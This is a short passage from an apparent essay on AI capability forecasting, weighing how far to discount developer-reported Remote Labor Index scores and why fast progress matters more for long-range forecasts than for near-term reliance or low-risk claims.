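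The argument for light discounting is that an underestimate hurts a forecast as much as an overestimate, and fast progress can soon make up for a discount. On the Remote Labor Index, even a two-fifths cut to the latest score amounted to about three months of progress. For a forecast of what agents will be able to do at the end of 2027, whether that pace lasts matters more than whether a developer exaggerated this autumn's result.

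The time argument is the better one for forecasting what AI will be able to do a year or more ahead. It is much weaker for judging what a customer can rely on this month, and it gives no reason to be less strict about a claim of low risk, since rapid progress makes such a claim outdated sooner. It also assumes that progress continues. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety found no tendency for agents to fail more often on projects that had taken people longer, and agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it. If most of the unsolved projects are of that kind, the next 40 points could take much longer than the last 40.
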